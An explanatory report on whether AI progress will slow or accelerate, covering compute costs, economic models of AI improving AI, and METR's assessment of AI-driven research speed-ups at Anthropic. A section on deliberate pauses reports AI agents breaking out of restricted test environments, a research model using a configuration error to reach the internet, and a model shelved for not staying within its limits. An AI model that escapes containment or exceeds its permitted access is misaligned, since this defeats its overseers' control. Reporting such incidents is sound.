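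Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, but an article in The Information argues that capital has replaced compute as the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. If a developer borrowed that at 8.5% and repaid it over five years, the payments would be nearly $13 billion a year, excluding electricity and staff. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $47 billion in May 2026 would cover the payments on fewer than four such gigawatts, even if the company had no other costs.

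Developers also have to order capacity before they know how much customers will want (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026). They lose money if they order too much and customers if they order too little. The Anthropic deals are good evidence that investors were willing to lend in early 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2029, because the deals rely on suppliers whose own sales depend on the boom. A fall in demand for AI would hurt Anthropic, Broadcom and Google at the same time. The revenue available to repay the loans will depend on how quickly customers adopt AI.

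### How much slower compute would delay progress

Whitfill and colleagues tried to convert a slowdown in compute into a delay in years. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, and that algorithms improve as developers run more experiments, which also take compute. Ideas get harder to find in their model, so algorithmic efficiency can grow steadily only if the compute for experiments grows too. If training and experiments each take a constant share of the total, then:

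growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

In this model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. The model rules out an intelligence explosion by assumption, because extra research labour, human or artificial, does nothing to relieve a shortage of compute.

They tested part of this by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in a family use much the same algorithms. Horizons rose with training compute in roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, though the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. They call this evidence limited, and it doesn't cover the other half of the argument, that compute drives algorithmic progress. Compute and horizons both grew steadily between 2019 and 2025, but so did OpenAI's staff, so we can't tell from the history alone whether compute or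 staff mattered.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans, as reported in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the old trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

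The result depends heavily on whether each increase in compute keeps producing the same proportional gain. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed the gains to shrink, as the flattening line suggests they might, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made little difference. Halving compute growth still reduced horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

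Progress since the paper appeared has changed the forecast more than either adjustment. The paper's baseline was the old seven-month doubling time, but recent estimates are close to four months. If the horizon doubles every four months from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, it reaches one month (about 167 working hours) around May 2027. If it starts from 5 hours, the bottom of METR's range, it reaches one month in October 2027. Both dates are before the projected slowdown. A compute shortage after 2028 would therefore barely delay abilities that are close today, but it could add years to the wait for a model that reliably completes months-long projects.

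### Whether scaling has reached its limits

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years, published its third report in November 2026. According to Constantin's summary, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (2026), the panel argues that more compute and data produced the main advances of the past five years, but that new, high-quality data is now running short and compute for the leading models costs too much. The panel adds that AI "is not yet paying its way" and that its economic effect doesn't yet appear in national statistics or company returns.

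The panel expects developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning, and doesn't predict that progress will stop. It also writes that the next five years should be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues, according to Smith's *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026). The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that progress could plausibly slow before 2030 because of shortages of data or energy, but that it could also plausibly continue steadily or accelerate. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) says that AI capability "is not plateauing".

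Developers can work around a shortage of text by using reinforcement learning or by training on synthetic data, which is text that AI systems write and developers then filter. Both work best where a computer can check the answers. Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers. This improves results without a larger training run, but it takes extra compute for every question, which worsens the chip shortage.

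Better algorithms relieve both shortages. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year, though their data fit anything from twofold to 37-fold. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

The recent growth in time horizons suggests that these methods have helped a lot. If each doubling takes 4.6 times the effective compute, three doublings a year take almost 100 times. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year. Either algorithms have improved nearly 20-fold a year, or reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have increased time horizons more for a given amount of compute than the old relationship implied. The AI100 panel is probably right that developers can't keep making progress for much longer by training larger models on more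 human writing. But developers had already begun to change their methods by 2024, and progress sped up.

### Deliberate pauses

Developers can also choose to slow down. OpenAI did so twice in 2026, after its agents broke out of restricted test environments. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed training them on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

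During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its systems. They found several, including previously unknown software flaws. The company fixed these and barred internet access during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

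Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities in the summer of 2026 and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. Customers can't use a shelved model, but the developer can still learn from it and use it internally, so shelving a model may slow adoption more than it slows progress in capability.

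The pauses caused little direct delay. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, so even a complete halt would have set the company back by less than a month. The new safeguards may slow it more. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute the monitored models use, according to the Russian magazine Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. For a company whose compute spending triples every year, that is about two months' growth.

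A longer slowdown would probably need an agreement, because a company that stops alone may lose customers and staff to rivals. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the pace needed managing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety. President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and the accord he signed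 with six technology companies on 29 September is voluntary.

Local opposition may slow construction even without such an agreement. Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in early November. Developers can build elsewhere, but they will have fewer suitable sites to choose from, because a site needs a large grid connection as well as permits.

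## Economic models of AI that improves AI

A developer that cannot get more chips can still improve its software, and AI systems now do part of that work. More efficient software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, which can then improve the software again, as in Good's intelligence explosion. But ideas get harder to find, and economists have built models to work out when the extra research labour outweighs the growing difficulty.

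### The standard model

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful work AI systems do with a given amount of compute, and let R be research effort. The usual equation is:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ ÷ A^β

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in the model Bloom and colleagues fitted to chips, and λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually expect λ to be less than 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and take time to coordinate.

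Now suppose that AI systems can do all of the research, and that the developer runs them on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A then doubles the number of automated researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

The returns to research effort, r, are λ ÷ β. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls, and if r equals 1, A grows exponentially. Later papers take this ratio from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research.

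When λ is 1, r is the number of times efficiency, A, doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. At r = 1.25, doubling the effort doubles efficiency, and therefore the automated workforce, 1.25 times, which is more than the one doubling needed to double cumulative effort again in the same time. At r = 0.7, the workforce grows by less than one doubling, so the next doubling of effort takes longer.

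The table shows how many months each doubling of A takes if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling | r = 1.25 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 10.4 | 12 | 16 |
| Third | 9.1 | 12 | 22 |
| Fourth | 7.9 | 12 | 29 |
| Fifth | 6.9 | 12 | 39 |

At r = 1.25, β is 0.8, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. At r = 0.7, β is about 1.43, and each doubling multiplies it by about 0.74. These figures treat the growth rate as constant within each doubling. If it changes continuously from the same starting rate, the first doubling takes 11.2 months at r = 1.25 and 14 months at r = 0.7, but the ratio of each doubling time to the next is the same either way.

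Even when r is above 1, it doesn't determine how fast progress accelerates. That depends on the difference between λ and β, and on how long the first doubling takes. If λ is 1 and r is 1.25, progress takes about seven years to become ten times as fast. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, r is still 1.25, but the same speedup takes more than 13 years.

A value of r below 1 wouldn't rule out a burst of fast progress either, because full automation would raise R suddenly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day. These figures imply a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. To reach it, OpenAI would have to use all of this capacity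 for research, and expert-level AI would have to cost no more to run than today's models.

Suppose automation raises research effort only tenfold, with λ = 1 and r = 0.7. The first doubling of A then takes 1.2 months instead of 12. Each later doubling takes longer than the one before, and progress returns to its old pace after almost eight doublings. Together, those doublings take about two and a half years, compared with nearly eight years at the old pace.

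### Estimates of r

When A and R both grow at constant rates, the rise in R^λ exactly offsets the rise in A^β. It follows that:

r = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R

Chips improved by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7% a year, so by this formula r for chips was about 5. (It would be lower if R counted only people and not equipment.) This did not lead to runaway growth, because a high r has that effect only if the technology does its own research, and better chips did not supply most of the labour for designing the next ones.

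*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates for software. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill studied vision and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Field | Researchers | Central estimate of r | Range |
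|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and that estimate has serious weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published in a field. If they drew the field too narrowly, they missed people elsewhere whose work helped. Compute also grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress they attribute to software may have come from larger training runs. Chan and colleagues point out that this would make the estimate of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, which would make them too low.

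Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less. To estimate how quickly this could happen, they averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, or an r of about 1.39. They assumed the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace of improvement in training software. Under these assumptions, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth at the original pace takes five weeks.

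A λ of 1.40 is odd because it implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. λ is supposed to represent duplicated work, which would make progress less than twice as fast, and Tadepalli doesn't allow values above 1. With λ set to 1 and r unchanged, the same calculation gives 23 months instead of 17, so the result depends much less on λ than on the other assumptions. These are that AI already does all the research, that nothing else holds it back, and that r stays the same while software becomes about 360 times more efficient. Chan and colleagues state these assumptions, and note that economists have tested such models only on growth of a few per cent a year.

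### The time each round takes

At r = 1.25, all the doublings together take 93 months, so the model reaches infinity in under eight years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on these models expects that to happen in reality. They expect some limit to take over first, though the model may still describe much of the rise before then.

Ord's main objection is that the usual equation predicts infinite values of A too readily. Because it raises A to a fixed power, any growth faster than exponential makes A infinite at a finite date. In his counterexample, the growth rate of A is proportional to the logarithm of A. The growth rate then rises exponentially, as in Kurzweil's "double exponential", and A outgrows every ordinary exponential but remains finite at every date. Nobody has evidence precise enough to choose between these equations.

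He also argues that modellers have neglected how long each round of the feedback loop takes, from one AI system to its successor. However large the gain from each round, A can't become infinite at a finite date unless the time per round shrinks towards zero.

Leading developers' training runs can take three months or more. In the example with r = 1.25, the eleventh doubling takes three months and later ones take less. To keep up this pace after the eleventh doubling, developers would have to get more than one doubling from each training run, or keep improving a model without retraining it. Chan and colleagues mention such improvements as a possible way around the delay, but say it is unclear how far they could go.

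### Compute for experiments

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If the number of automated researchers doubles and the number of chips doesn't, each researcher can run half as many experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 2 and wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a company uses 2% more compute per researcher. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is zero, companies need the inputs in fixed proportions, as a bicycle maker needs two wheels for every frame.

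The table shows total research effort as labour grows and compute stays fixed, assuming the two start with equal weight.

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour only doubles research effort, because the scarce input limits it. For any σ below 1, extra labour in this example can multiply research effort by at most 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)). This limit rises steeply as σ approaches 1, reaching 32 at σ = 5/6 (about 0.83).

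Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a similar case, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress about 30-fold. A compute shortage would then rule out infinite growth but still allow decades of progress in a year. Progress would slow again once research effort neared its ceiling, because ideas would keep getting harder to find.

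Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the conditions for explosive growth when compute is fixed. If σ is above 1, r still has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

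The condition at σ = 1 is much harder to meet than it looks. By one published estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's share of research effort is also a third, even the estimate of 1.89 for language models falls to 0.63.

### Why Whitfill and Wu got two answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute as prices changed. They had 27 yearly observations across the four companies, from between 2014 and 2024. Compute had become far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had shifted their spending towards it. From this, they estimated a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

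They then counted experiments instead of calculations. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need to test it near the size of the latest models. As those models grow, these experiments take more compute. By this count, experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, but the companies had spent a rising share of their money on them, as companies do when they can't replace experiments with labour. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. A σ of zero means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

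Better algorithms alone don't solve this problem. They make experiments cheaper, but they also make the best model a company can train more powerful, so the company can afford only the same number of full-size experiments as before.

The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most of the companies, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption kept the number of full-size experiments a company could run constant, so the second estimate provides little evidence about what companies do when that number changes. The ratio may also be badly wrong. A later estimate of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute attributes about 90% to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define experiments differently, but their ratios differ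 by a factor of 27.

Other evidence gives some support to the view that experiments have to grow. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) found that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and test. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. But developers already use scaling laws to extrapolate from small models, and better scaling laws would let them learn more from small experiments. If automated researchers steadily improved those laws, they could relieve much of the compute shortage.

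### Whether the feedback already sustains itself

The standard model describes a time when AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether today's partial automation is already enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of people and the amount of compute stopped growing. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, because progress need not become infinite or compress years into months.

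They multiply three quantities: the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort (r), the extra research effort from a more capable model, and the extra capability from more efficient software. The feedback sustains itself if the product is above 1. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, so r is 1. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that multiplying effective compute by e, about 2.7, raises the Epoch Capabilities Index by 6.5 points. For the feedback to sustain itself, each extra point therefore has to increase research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

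Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, the index rose 16 points. Engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Assuming they had gained nothing at the start of the period, their productivity rose 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that faster engineering speeds up research as a whole by less.

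The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%. Estimates of how fast software efficiency improves range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If it improves tenfold while research effort triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, which even today's gains would exceed. If it improves 2.5-fold, the threshold is 18%. Research effort may also have grown much faster than threefold lately, which would mean a lower r. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. The calculation is good evidence that the gains per point were too small if r was near 1, but weak evidence about r.

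Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gains per point to rise as models become more useful to researchers. The recent rate could therefore be faster than the average since early 2025.

An acceleration could still be brief or narrow. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that stage's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. And if AI keeps improving mainly at tasks with a clear score, AI research could accelerate without a similar acceleration in the rest of the economy.

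In a slower feedback loop, better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which are used to build better AI. This loop could sustain an acceleration that software improvements alone could not, but it can run only as fast as companies can build factories and data centres.

### Tasks that only people can do

Automation may also leave some research tasks to people for a long time. If those tasks make up a tenth of the work, and research requires every task in fixed proportion, automating everything else can make research at most ten times as fast. The limit is higher if researchers can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work by doing more of another. With an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, a figure Tadepalli takes from an economic model of automation, the limit is about 370 times.

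Tadepalli's October 2026 paper separates two kinds of progress that the standard model combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. In the standard model, enough copies of a weak researcher equal one brilliant researcher. Tadepalli considers this implausible, so in his model extra copies can't do a task beyond the AI's ability.

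Efficiency and capability then both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, automated work becomes abundant, but people still have to do the remaining tasks, which limits overall progress. If only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more tasks, leaving less AI labour for each.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
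| Returns on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Returns on capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | | | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations, which used inputs drawn from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more dependable result is that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations.

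The estimate for efficiency is a ratio of two growth rates. Each year, software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient and the number of researchers grows about 2.4-fold. Tadepalli estimated the growth in efficiency by combining four measurements, which differ widely. The one he considers most relevant, based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed test score, would give a return of 1.36 if used alone. A measurement that counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale would give 0.10. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth met both conditions, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

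He estimates capability by assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Using the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the research work still left to people. This looks too fast, because the two doublings between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 would then have automated 84% of the remaining human work in six months. Yet Anthropic reports that by August 2026 its AI was doing only 26% of its research and development work with no more than high-level supervision. Part of the gap may be work that AI could do but the company still gives to people. But the gap is large, and METR's tasks are tidier than most research.

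Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for experiments, the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. If experiments and labour are strong complements, meeting both of his conditions still wouldn't be enough. But his model includes AI with better research judgement than any person's only as a gain in efficiency, and such AI might make better use of scarce experiments.

### Conditions without dates

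The three 2026 papers have compatible results because they cover different situations. Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen after full automation if nothing else slowed progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether partial automation has already crossed a lower threshold. Tadepalli asks whether research would keep accelerating in the long run if AI kept taking over tasks but never took over all of them. An r slightly above 1 could be correct in all three papers and still lead to an explosion only in the scenario Chan and colleagues consider.

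None of the models predicts when AI will be able to do the research. People who use them to predict a date have to estimate this themselves, usually by extending a trend such as METR's time horizons. The models show that diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion, because large enough growth in research labour can overcome them.

Faster progress inside one company can't show whether r is above 1 either. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. We would expect this if r were above 1, but a sudden increase in automated labour would have the same effect at first even if r were 0.7. Distinguishing the two cases would require several more doublings, or a period in which compute and staff stayed constant.

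Experiments could give an answer sooner. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare the teams' progress. This would be expensive, but using AI labour instead of people would cost less. A cheaper but weaker method is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Developers could also publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on the last of these.

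## Records from inside AI companies

Only AI companies have the data needed to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released some in the second half of 2026, and the figures seem to conflict. METR, which assessed Anthropic from the inside, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably because of AI. OpenAI's and Google's records suggest that, in real research work, AI agents reliably finish only tasks that take a person about 15 minutes or less.

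### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces much of what they wrote.

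Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR also reports considerable disagreement within its team.

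The result depends partly on models that outsiders can't use. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, it estimated the acceleration at 1.7, and the newer models raised the estimate to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after it. The unreleased models make that interpretation less plausible.

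METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely. A developer whose compute grows at a steady rate faces diminishing returns, so it needs a remarkable increase in something else to speed up this much. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but no faster than before. METR thinks about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses METR's uncertainty about this number. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since.

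If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.18 times the old one. AI would then be speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.6.

The amount of code Anthropic produces gives a rough check on this. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa worked out what this implies for researchers, in a personal analysis that some of his colleagues dispute. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has sped up nothing else. In his simplest model:

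researcher's output = √(code × other work)

Eight times the code then multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. This estimate hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved time from coding to other work, so AI must have made each hour of coding far more productive to yield eight times the code. With more time for the other work, their total output rises by nearly the same factor.

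Research also needs compute, so the company as a whole speeds up less than its researchers do. Kwa uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

research speed = (researcher productivity)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, a 2.8-fold gain in productivity makes research about 1.8 times as fast. In late 2025, contributors were merging 2.5 times as much code as in the early period. By the same calculation, research was about 1.3 times as fast. These figures roughly agree with METR's guess for October and with its view that AI had a smaller role at first.

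Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, though. AI may write longer programs to do the same thing, and people use it for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central estimate of the gain in researchers' productivity is 2.5, but it falls to about 2 if Anthropic's code is now 1.8 times as long as it needs to be and AI helps less with the most important code.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls on the company's Slack, where those using the best internal model said on average that it made them 12 times as productive. METR called this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and because a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain in the company's. By Greenblatt's formula, a true 12-fold gain would make research almost four times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range. When METR (2026)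 reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found similar problems with a staff survey, including the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. People are also bad at judging such gains. In an earlier METR trial, developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The index consists of tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, so scores could rise twice as fast without a similar change in work that is harder to specify.

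Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 25% higher than the one METR measured, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that Anthropic was catching up with the leading companies for much of this time. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have already shown to work.

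OpenAI's progress gives some support to this explanation. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the index. That is only 17% faster than Epoch's figure of 14 points a year for the best models from any company since late 2024. OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily, so if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, we might expect a larger effect at OpenAI.

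But OpenAI's heavy use of agents is recent. In June 2026 its agents still did fewer hours of work than its human researchers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). An average that starts in August 2025 would mostly hide an acceleration that began this summer.

METR's estimate could be too low for other reasons. Some growth rates at Anthropic had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical usefulness.

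METR also found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This goes against the worry that a shortage of compute for experiments will soon cancel the benefit of extra AI labour. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and says it is not confident in its current view.

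### Spending and other inputs

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They left open how much came from AI.

Their finding seems to contradict METR's, but the only input METR confidently ruled out was faster growth in training compute. Anthropic may have hired faster, run more experiments or spent more on agents. Spending on agents also buys AI labour, so one analyst could count it as an input and another as a contribution from AI.

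How long the acceleration can last depends partly on its main cause. If Anthropic is progressing faster because it is increasing its spending faster, the acceleration will end when the company can no longer keep increasing its spending faster. If better models are helping each dollar of research produce more progress, the acceleration could continue with steadier budgets.

### What Anthropic withheld

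METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

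Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

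This is a fair reason for secrecy, but the secrecy makes METR's 80% figure impossible to check. METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time of the assessment, and evidence of fast progress could attract investors as well as regulators.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the analysis would cover how the company measured up to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. The policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research, and METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

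### Research that Claude leads

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", with no more than high-level supervision from people. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so rating errors could affect the trend. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from the trend that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first 26% was.

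The share of work that Claude leads, according to the index, is too small to explain the acceleration METR found. If that work took no human time and everything else took as long as before, researchers would get through the same work 1.35 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, research as a whole would then speed up by about 18%, compared with the 60% implied by METR's guess. Most of AI's contribution would therefore come from helping people with the other 74% of the work. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, but they described early signs that it would soon make important contributions on its own.

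In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may be hard to please when they judge work on their own questions. Still, OpenAI's staff also report good engineering but weak research judgement.

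### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI published data on its agents' real research work in September 2026 and updated them in November. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI also found that success depended heavily on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Success rate |
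|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

An average over all these tasks therefore depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. If researchers assign more monitoring and less systems code, the average rises even if the agents stay the same.

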